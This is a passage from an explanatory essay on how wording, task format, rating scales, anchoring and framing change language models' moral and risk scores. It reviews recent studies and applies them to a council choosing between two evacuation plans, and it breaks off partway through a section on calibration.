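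How much precision a procedure needs depends on how close the options are. Under the council's rule, a point of expected injury cancels one point of welfare. If it cancelled k points instead, plan A would score 70 - 8k and plan B 62 - 3k, so B would win once k passed 1.6. The money value of a life typically differed by more than a factor of 1.6 between the highest and lowest of the five contexts, though the average difference between two contexts was a factor of about 1.4.

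## Changes of wording, task format and rating scale

A scoring model can give the same plan different scores because its answers are partly random, because the description of the plan was reworded, or because the prompt asks for the score in a different way. Averaging many runs removes only the randomness.

### Repeated runs and small edits

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures all three effects using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found that all kept the original conflict.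 Six of the versions were written to manipulate the verdict, and the other five changed only details or style.

The researchers ran every original post three times, because a verdict that changes when the text is changed might also have changed had the text stayed the same. They used the share of posts that did not get three identical verdicts as the noise floor.

| Verdicts that changed (%) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
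|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor (three runs not identical) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| New point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in the system message | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

Surface edits removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. They changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is no more than noise.

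That probably understates the effect, because each altered post was run only once, while the noise floor comes from three runs, which have more chances to disagree. If a model departs from its usual verdict in one run out of 20, three runs will fail to agree in about 14 per cent of cases (1 - 0.95³ = 0.143), but a single new run will differ only about 5 per cent of the time. A noise floor of 8.3 per cent therefore corresponds to perhaps 3 to 6 per cent for a single run. Even without this adjustment, GPT-4.1's rate of changed verdicts was nearly twice its noise floor. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect beyond the noise.

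### Point of view and ambiguous cases

The two point-of-view rewrites changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts overall, more than noise can explain. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent. The other rewrite kept the first person of the original posts, only dropping the forum's jargon and ending with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3 per cent. Much of the effect may therefore come from taking the story out of a forum where the usual verdict favours the narrator. In both rewrites, the models blamed a single party less often and blamed everyone or no one more often.

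The verdicts changed most where the model was already undecided. The researchers had each model judge 200 posts 15 times and computed the normalised entropy of the answers:

NE = -Σ p(k) × ln p(k) / ln 5

Here p(k) is the share of runs that gave verdict k, out of five possible verdicts. NE is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all five. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, and a split of 9 to 6 gives 0.42. According to the fitted curves, an altered text will change the verdict 15 to 25 per cent of the time when NE is about 0.05, and 35 to 55 per cent of the time when it is 0.4. When a model is almost evenly divided between two verdicts, even a slight change to the text can switch it from one to the other.

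A case that gets different verdicts in repeated runs will probably be sensitive to wording too, so repeated runs give designers an easy but imperfect warning sign. In the main analysis, the correlation between entropy and changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71.

Verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0 per cent of the time, those that blamed everyone 50.6 per cent, those that blamed the narrator 29.8 per cent and those that blamed the other party 8.9 per cent. I trust the order of these rates more than their size, because they don't match the reported overall rate of 12.4 per cent. Since 55.6 per cent of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the four rates imply that at least 18 per cent of all verdicts changed.

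### The format of the task

By default, the models gave a verdict and then explained it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three other formats on 1,200 texts. The first asked for the explanation before the verdict. The second moved the same instructions into the system message, the part of a prompt where developers put standing instructions. The third gave the model only the post, and a separate model sorted the resulting advice into the five verdicts. The verdict was the same in all three of these formats in 35.7 per cent of cases.

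The format without instructions accounts for much of this disagreement. In that format, the models gave no verdict on unaltered posts 21 per cent of the time, and the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Free-form advice is also difficult to sort, and two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on 66 per cent of it. When only the formats with explicit instructions were compared, including the default, 64.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts stayed the same.

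They describe format as the largest source of instability. This is clearly right for free-form advice but less certain for the other formats, because the 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts and therefore a much larger share of ambiguous cases than the full set.

Four models that reason before answering (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the same 1,200 texts when the task format changed. They rechecked their conclusions more often in cases where their verdicts differed between formats, presumably because those cases were harder.

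These results all concern verdicts, which, like the council's threshold for rights, show only which side of a line a judgement falls on, not how far it moved. The flip rates are therefore most relevant to constraints, and only for plans about as close to the threshold as these posts were to the boundary between two verdicts. A designer using a weighted sum needs to know the size of the change, which these experiments did not measure.

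### When a changed judgement is a fault

A scoring model should respond to some changes in a description. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes that often sway people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a common moral rule. Their variations spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

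The study covered 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered every version 60 times, spread over three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so random variation and the effects of format mostly averaged out. Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept strictly to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the rest, so a designer can't avoid these shifts just by choosing a strict model.

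A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models', but with different triggers. People shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points), then for vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent, but its correlation was lower, at 0.50. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

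A shift isn't justified just because people make it too. A parent may be entitled to take risks for their own child that they wouldn't take for a stranger, but a council official should not score an evacuation plan more leniently because their relatives live in the building. Spelling out benefits is informative if the reader could not have inferred them, and otherwise only draws attention to them. A description of screams may show how severe the suffering is, or it may add nothing to a report that already gives the severity. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant additions of the same kind, so any extra sentence might have caused some of the shift.

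A change in point of view may similarly justify a different verdict. A first-person post is testimony from someone with an interest in the verdict, while a third-person account seems to present established facts, so a careful judge might reasonably trust them differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even rewrites meant to preserve the content can alter what the reader infers about intentions. Moving the instructions to the system message adds no information about the case, so a resulting change in verdict can't be defended in this way.

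A designer could show the council both descriptions and ask it to name a fact that appears in only one of them and that it would accept as a reason for a different score. The council would probably find no such fact in "the crew will rush residents out at night" and "the crew will move residents overnight". If only one description mentions that the lifts are out of order, the scores should differ.

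*Incoherent by Design* found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of pairs of answers. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B four scenarios, with three wordings for each ethical school, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for conflicts. The 78 per cent figure represents 7 of the 9 pairs under deontology in one scenario, where someone tells their mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the shops. The average over all four scenarios was 25 per cent for deontology and about 20 per cent for utilitarianism.

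The wordings in the dementia scenario asked different questions. One said that lying violates a universal duty and asked whether this was morally correct. Another asked about telling the truth, which it described as putting a rule before the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both of Llama's answers called the matter complex and said it depended on consequences, among other things. The study counts this pair as a conflict because one answer describes what the judgement depends on, while the other states what a person ought to weigh. Most readers would see a difference of emphasis. The study also has no human comparison, so it gives little reason to think these models are less coherent than people who answer the same questions.

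### The rating scale

A designer who has settled the wording still has to choose the numbers. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, kept the rest of the prompt fixed and varied only the scale. They had five recent models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. Their 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without decimals and with or without negative numbers. To compare a raw score r from scales with different limits, they rescaled it:

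z = (r - lowest) / (highest - lowest)

Changing one feature of the scale moved z by a little under 0.10 on average and moved about one text in five from one third of the scale to another. Rounding explains part of this, since a whole-number scale from 1 to 3 allows only three scores. On a 21-point scale, however, switching between decimals and whole numbers still moved z by 0.078, and rounding to the nearest point can account for at most 0.025 of that. Some of the remainder is probably random variation between runs.

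Toxicity was the least stable of the three, with between 29 and 40 per cent of comments changing category, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of texts for political leaning and 8 to 10 per cent for sentiment. None of these is a moral judgement, but toxicity is fairly close to a harm score. Political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites, while toxicity runs from none to a great deal. On scales such as -10 to 10, the models seemed to treat the midpoint, 0, as "not toxic", so they placed many more comments in the top third. Jo and colleagues recommend starting scales for toxicity at zero, and the same should apply to scales for the severity of an injury.

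Moral scores were steadier in Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, scored six kinds of material on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. One kind was decisions in moral dilemmas, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The correlation averaged 0.958 across the three scales for the moral decisions, compared with 0.74 for chatbot answers to open-ended questions.

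This is the most direct evidence on moral scores, and it is encouraging. But a high correlation is easier to reach when the items differ greatly. If the scores had a standard deviation of 35 points out of 100, a correlation of 0.958 would still leave a typical error of about 7 points, which is larger than plan A's 3-point lead over plan B.

The researchers also compared the models with 12 graduate students on 25 of the moral decisions. Agreement was 0.891 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.843 from 0 to 10 and 0.857 from 0 to 100. Across all the material, agreement was also highest on the shortest scale (0.853, against 0.805 and 0.840), but for the chatbot answers it was highest on the scale from 0 to 10. I wouldn't choose a scale for moral scores on this basis, because 25 decisions are too few to establish such small differences. The published moral prompt also mentions a scale from 0 to 100 before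 it asks for a number in the chosen range. If the researchers used it as printed, the instructions for the two shorter scales were contradictory.

### Favoured numbers and avoided extremes

Some of the instability arises because written scores tend to cluster on a few numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark the same answers to mathematics, science, coding and chat questions on 13 main scales and several further ranges. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top mark 78.9 per cent of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of cases, apparently because 7 is more familiar than 7.2. When both scales are converted to marks out of 100, an answer that scored 5 on the first and 7.0 on the second drops from 100 to 80.

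On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5 per cent of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, but few designers would choose such a range. On equally narrow ranges with round upper limits, about 15 per cent moved that much. Even the ordinary change from 0-5 to 0-10 moved 20 per cent of scores by more than 10 points on a test of whether answers followed detailed instructions. Tasks that require judgement were generally more sensitive than tasks with a checkable answer, so ethical ratings may be among the more sensitive.

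A model's tendency to repeat certain numbers also matters for thresholds. If the scoring model often gives 0.7, many plans will fall exactly on the council's threshold for rights, and their outcome will depend on whether the rule applies to scores "below 0.70" or "0.70 or below".

A model can also avoid the ends of a scale, which is called central-tendency bias. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), models scored drawings of a clock, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have scored 5. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also pulled scores towards the middle. GPT-5 was within one point of the correct score 92 per cent of the time, so the bias would not have shown up in the usual summary of accuracy.

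Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a mistake about a drawing that deserves 0 can only raise its score. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image classifier trained on such drawings. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0 per cent of GPT-5's scores and 25.6 per cent of the classifier's, so GPT-5 is biased towards the middle, but less than the raw counts suggest.

The tendency to avoid extreme scores does not appear everywhere. GPT-5-mini gave top marks freely to the answers in Kim and colleagues' tests. A designer has to check the scoring model on cases that deserve extreme scores. If the model never gives a rights score below 0.2, a constraint that excludes plans scoring below 0.15 will never exclude any.

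### How rescaling can reverse the choice

Suppose the council asks for the welfare gain on three scales and converts each answer to a 100-point scale. The expected losses from injury stay at 8 for plan A and 3 for plan B. The raw scores on the last two scales are invented.

| Welfare scale | Raw scores, A and B | Rescaled, A and B | Totals, A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 70 and 62 | 70 and 62 | 62 and 59 | A |
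| 0 to 5, whole numbers | 3 and 3 | 60 and 60 | 52 and 57 | B |
| -10 to 10, with decimals | 7.0 and 6.2 | 85 and 81 | 77 and 78 | B |

On the scale from 0 to 5, a welfare gain of 70 corresponds to 3.5, which the model has to round. If it rounds down to 3, plan A loses its advantage in welfare, and plan B wins because it is safer. If it rounds up to 4, plan A wins by 15 points.

No rounding occurs on the scale from -10 to 10. The model treats 0 as "no gain", as the models in Jo and colleagues' study seemed to treat it as "not toxic", so it uses only the upper half of the scale. This halves the gap between the plans from 8 points to 4. The gap in expected injury is still 5 points, so it now determines which plan is chosen, even though the model's assessment of the two plans is the same in the first and last rows.

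### Remedies and their effects

Giving the models detailed criteria did almost nothing to reduce scale effects. When Jo and colleagues had the models score each dimension of a rubric before giving a final score, the average movement changed by less than 0.007. More reasoning helped slightly in the three open-weight models. Kim and colleagues tested more specific changes to the prompt, as did the clock-drawing researchers.

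| Remedy | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what earns the top score | Mathematics scores off by over 10 points | 64.8% | 3.2% |
| Say what earns the top score | Chat scores off by over 10 points | 97.1% | 71.6% |
| List the permitted scores | Mathematics scores off by over 10 points | 64.8% | 25.4% |
| List the permitted scores | Chat scores off by over 10 points | 97.1% | 93.7% |
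| Show 30 scored examples | Drawings deserving 5 that got 5 | 22% | 52% |
| Show 30 scored examples | Drawings deserving 0 that got 0 | 35% | 41% |
| Remove clinical terms | Drawings deserving 5 that got 5 | 22% | 5% |

The mathematics and chat results compare GPT-5-mini's scores on the range from 6.2 to 7.2 with its scores on the range from 0 to 5. The drawing results are for GPT-5.

Telling the model to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer worked very well in mathematics, where everyone knows what a correct answer is, but helped much less with chat. Evacuation plans are more like chat in this respect, so the council would have to describe what a welfare gain of 100 looks like. That description would help more with scoring plans close to it than with scoring plans in the middle of the scale.

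Someone has to supply the right scores for scored examples. Clinicians can do that for clock drawings. The council could use its own past rulings on rights, which would bring the scoring model closer to the council's standards, including any mistaken ones.

Better models also tend to give steadier scores when the rating scale changes. Kim and colleagues compared 17 models on the scales 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, using science and mathematics questions. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3 per cent for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 99.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the small Qwen3 8B (15.7 per cent) was steadier than the stronger GPT-5-mini (22.7 per cent).

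Sauter and Schirmer averaged the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations for the original dilemmas and for the altered ones, giving more weight to dilemmas where the alteration had changed the answer. Subtracting this average difference while the model answered could cancel its response to the added context, and adding it made the response stronger. The method lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. It requires access to the model's internals, and the designer must already know which responses to context are faults.

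Jo and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to repeat an analysis on at least one other scale. The council would score both plans again on the new scale and check whether the same one wins. If the winner changes, the plans are too close to rank by these scores, and the council will have to choose between them on other grounds.

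## Anchoring and framing

A number elsewhere in the prompt can also change a score. Psychologists call this pull of an earlier number on a later estimate "anchoring". In the classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure is the anchoring index, the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor:

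index = (estimate after high anchor - estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor - low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did.

Suppose the council's file on plan A mentions the share of residents who pay their rent online. When the file gives 5 per cent, the scoring model puts the probability of a serious injury at 0.10. When it gives 25 per cent, the model's estimate rises to 0.16. The anchoring index is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.3. Plan A's total falls from 62 to 57.2, so the procedure selects plan B, which scores 59.

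Plan B overtakes plan A once p passes 0.1375, a rise of 0.0375. Dividing that rise by the index gives the increase in the anchor needed to change the decision.

| Index | Rise in the anchor that changes the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 12.5 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 7.5 percentage points |

This assumes that the anchor affects only plan A. If it raised both plans' injury probabilities equally, plan A would stay ahead until the rise reached 0.15, because most of the extra loss would cancel out. The danger is therefore greater when the model scores each plan in a separate prompt and the prompts contain different numbers.

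The right index for the rent figure is 0, but some anchors should affect the estimate. Suppose the model's other evidence is worth 30 past evacuations with an injury rate of 10 per cent, and the file then cites the injury rate in 20 comparable evacuations. Pooling the two gives the new figure a weight of 20/50, so the right index is 0.4. A model that ignored the figure would be making a mistake. An index is therefore evidence of bias only if we know how informative the anchor was.

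### Tests on factual questions

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. For 60 of them, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than some number (does Norway have more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?) and then asked for its estimate. They asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and computed the anchoring index from the median answers. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the range usually found in people (0.4 to 0.6).

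The other 40 questions follow an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114. Each counted as anchored if its answers differed significantly, and by more than 20 per cent on average, from those given without the statement.

| Questions anchored (%) | Higher or lower | Irrelevant statement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 34.2 | 51.1 |
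| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

The higher-or-lower questions had more effect on most models, but the numbers in them are harder to call irrelevant, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords seems to suggest that 2,500 is plausible. Both measures ignore the direction of the change, so an answer that moved away from the anchor could count as anchored.

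The two reasoning models at the bottom of the table did best, though GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was only slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1. Keeping the model fixed gives a better test of reasoning. When Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B set out a standard for its thinking before it answered, the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7 to 24.7 per cent, the largest improvement from any remedy they tried. The same instruction left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40 per cent, because it reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions and increased it on the others. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its share to 50.5 per cent.

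Reading a model's probabilities instead of its written answer doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) computed the probability that six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, assigned to each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The questions resembled Tversky and Kahneman's, with pairs of anchors 55 points apart. The probability-weighted average answer was usually higher with the higher anchor, but the size of the difference varied widely between models. All six models are very weak by current standards.

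### Where anchoring occurs and when it is strongest

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for anchoring. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without instruction tuning, 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. One answer was correct, and two others matched a low and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained either an anchor or a string of Xs.

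The anchor reduced the correct answer's lead over the answer that matched the anchor. To find the internal connections responsible, the researchers ran the prompt with the Xs, kept the activity in a selected set of connections, and replaced all other activity with that from the anchored prompt. If the correct answer regained its lead, the selected connections accounted for most of the effect. Their best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that even the smallest set of connections fully restored the lead.

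Low and high anchors acted through mostly the same connections. These were in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama, where Huang and colleagues had also found the effect. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most, so a fix that works on one version of a model might not work on another.

Owusu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by two of them, which linked anchoring to confidence. Models resisted anchors when they were confident in an answer, even a wrong one, and were susceptible when they had low confidence, even if the answer was accurate. Similarly, rewording changes a verdict most often when the model is already undecided. Anchoring may therefore affect ethical scores more than factual ones, since a model can't recall the injury risk of an evacuation that hasn't happened, but none of these experiments used moral scores.

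### The newest models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much stronger models. The first of five experiments, Experiment A, used 50 factual questions with known numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The other attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The index uses logarithms, so it compares proportional changes:

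index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) - ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) - ln(low anchor)]

The last column of the table comes from a trial with ten other questions. It gives the share of estimates for which the model gave the correct answer without an anchor.

| Model | Index, random number (95% interval) | Index, "reliable" source | Answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | -0.03 (-0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 | 80% |
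| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (-0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (-0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (-0.94 to 0.98) | -0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 (-0.23 to 2.23) | -0.37 | 15% |

The random numbers had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is a large improvement over the models of 2024 and early 2025, although the two studies measure anchoring differently. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B are too wide to show whether those models were anchored.

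The result is less reassuring for ethical scores than it looks, because the strongest models could already answer most of the trial questions correctly without an anchor. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini for this reason. The prompt also included a warning that the number was random, whereas a stray figure in a council file comes without one.

When the prompt called the source reliable, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved their answers nearly halfway towards its figures, even though those figures were always wrong and the models may have known many of the right answers. Trusting a reliable source is reasonable in general, but here the label was the only reason to trust it. If GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 also applied to injury probabilities, a "reliable" figure slightly more than twice plan A's p of 0.10 would raise p to about 0.138, enough for plan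 B to win.

### Anchors in an ethical procedure

A prompt for ethical scoring usually contains several numbers that could act as anchors. For each, the evidence of anchoring either comes from outside ethics or is missing.

The best-documented anchors are earlier scores in the same conversation. Valencia-Clavijo cites Stureborg and colleagues, who found that a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones when it judged several qualities, and Chen and colleagues, who found a similar effect in ratings of search results. This suggests that a welfare score of 70 for plan A could pull up the severity score that follows it. Asking for each score in a fresh conversation would prevent this but could bring back the compression that Marks and Vollberg found when models rated outcomes separately.

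Worked examples probably anchor scores too. Scored examples improved the marks GPT-5 gave to clock drawings, but if every example in the council's prompt had a rights score near 0.9, the model might score an intrusive plan too high. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing examples that cover the whole scale.

A form may also contain a default value, such as a severity of 50, that the model is supposed to overwrite. In another of Jhang's experiments, a prefilled answer shifted each model's average probability judgement by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the models were told that the answer had been set at random, whereas a default in a real form looks more like a recommendation.

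The threshold is probably the easiest anchor to overlook. Asking whether a plan's rights score is at least 0.70, and then what the score is, follows the same two steps as the SynAnchors questions. No test shows how far this would pull a moral score towards 0.70. When separate code applies the rule, the designer can leave the threshold out of the prompt with no loss. That isn't possible when the model applies the rule itself.

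### Irrelevant stories before a moral question

Irrelevant context can change a language model's moral judgements even when it contains no numbers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things such as a pleasant picnic, a morning getting ready for work or a foul smell before moral questions. On dilemmas where both options break a moral rule, the stories changed the probability of choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

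On easy cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the option that followed the rules. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any story at all, because in every model, unpleasant stories lowered this likelihood by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. Mood had a much clearer effect on Gemma 3 4B when it judged other people's behaviour. Its probability of answering "wrong" was 53 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

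### Omission bias and the word "no"

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in another way. Two matter especially for ethical choices. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. The other is a tendency to favour one answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would bring greater benefits, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

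A second study with nearly 500 people varied the wording so that "no" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again, and every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards "no", while people did not. 404 Media lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. It illustrates the effect with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model gives opposite advice if it answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on it.

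Both biases remained strong in more realistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost. Cheung and colleagues also found some evidence that the biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### Later tests of omission bias

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each with two versions that have the same possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. A model that answers "yes" to giving the word and "no" to objecting chooses a quick death for the deer in both versions. A model that answers "no" to both questions chooses opposite outcomes, which the researchers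 count as omission bias.

| Share of dilemmas (%) | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 |

The larger model did better in all three families that had two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but often made the opposite error. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed, which raised these rates. The selected dilemmas had an average omission rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a random sample from the full pool.

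Inaction always corresponds to "no" in this design, so a model that favours the word "no" would get the same result as one that favours inaction. Cheung and colleagues had distinguished between these two preferences.

Asking the models to reason first, or to state the relevant moral principle before applying it, lowered the average omission rate and made the answers more consistent across the two versions. It also made the models answer "yes" to both more often. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the omission rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that if a model has already leaned towards inaction, its later reasoning may defend that choice. A designer should therefore probably ask for the reasoning before the score.

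Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily a mistake. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might refuse both to order a risky operation and to cancel one already arranged. Lee and colleagues therefore don't claim that either action or inaction is morally better. This defence is weaker for the council, which is responsible for its residents whether a crew is waiting for an order or will start at midnight unless someone stops it. The defence doesn't apply to a preference for the word "no" itself, because the word has no moral importance.

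### Yes/no questions and graded scores

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes of this bias in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the prompt, and replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B.

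Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had the largest bias. When "yes" came first, it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action if endorsing it required "yes" than if it required "no", though this estimate rests on incomplete data. Putting "no" first reduced the gap to 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, estimates the effect of the word, and half their difference, 21 points, estimates the effect of its position. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for approving or rejecting.

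GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the reverse problem. Its answers to the approve and oppose questions were nearly consistent, with a gap of 8 points. But with the labels A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, whichever letter stood for it and wherever that letter appeared. A designer who checked only the two yes/no questions would have missed this. All the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning, but reasoning didn't reliably remove them in other models.

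Numerical ratings were much steadier. Haonan Huang also had the models rate each course of action and its alternative separately on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, varying the wording and the direction of the scale. The difference between the two ratings, on a scale from -1 to 1, typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms of the question. This favours having the scoring model give a number and separate code apply the threshold, over asking the model whether a plan is acceptable and using its yes or no as a moral constraint.

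A spread of 0.10 could change a close decision, and the story in these dilemmas always stayed the same. Neither Haonan Huang nor Lee and colleagues reversed the default while asking for a numerical score. The council could test this itself by scoring plan A once as an order it has yet to give and once as an operation that will go ahead unless it intervenes.

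## Calibration of probabilities and of moral scores

A model can give the same probability however the question is worded and still be wrong. The only way to check its probabilities is to compare them with what happens. The council can do this for the risk of a serious injury, but not for a rights score.

### Ten forecasts

Suppose that before each of ten evacuations, the scoring model estimated the probability of a serious injury, giving 0.2 for five of them and 0.6 for the other five.

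| Forecast | Evacuations | With a serious injury | Frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
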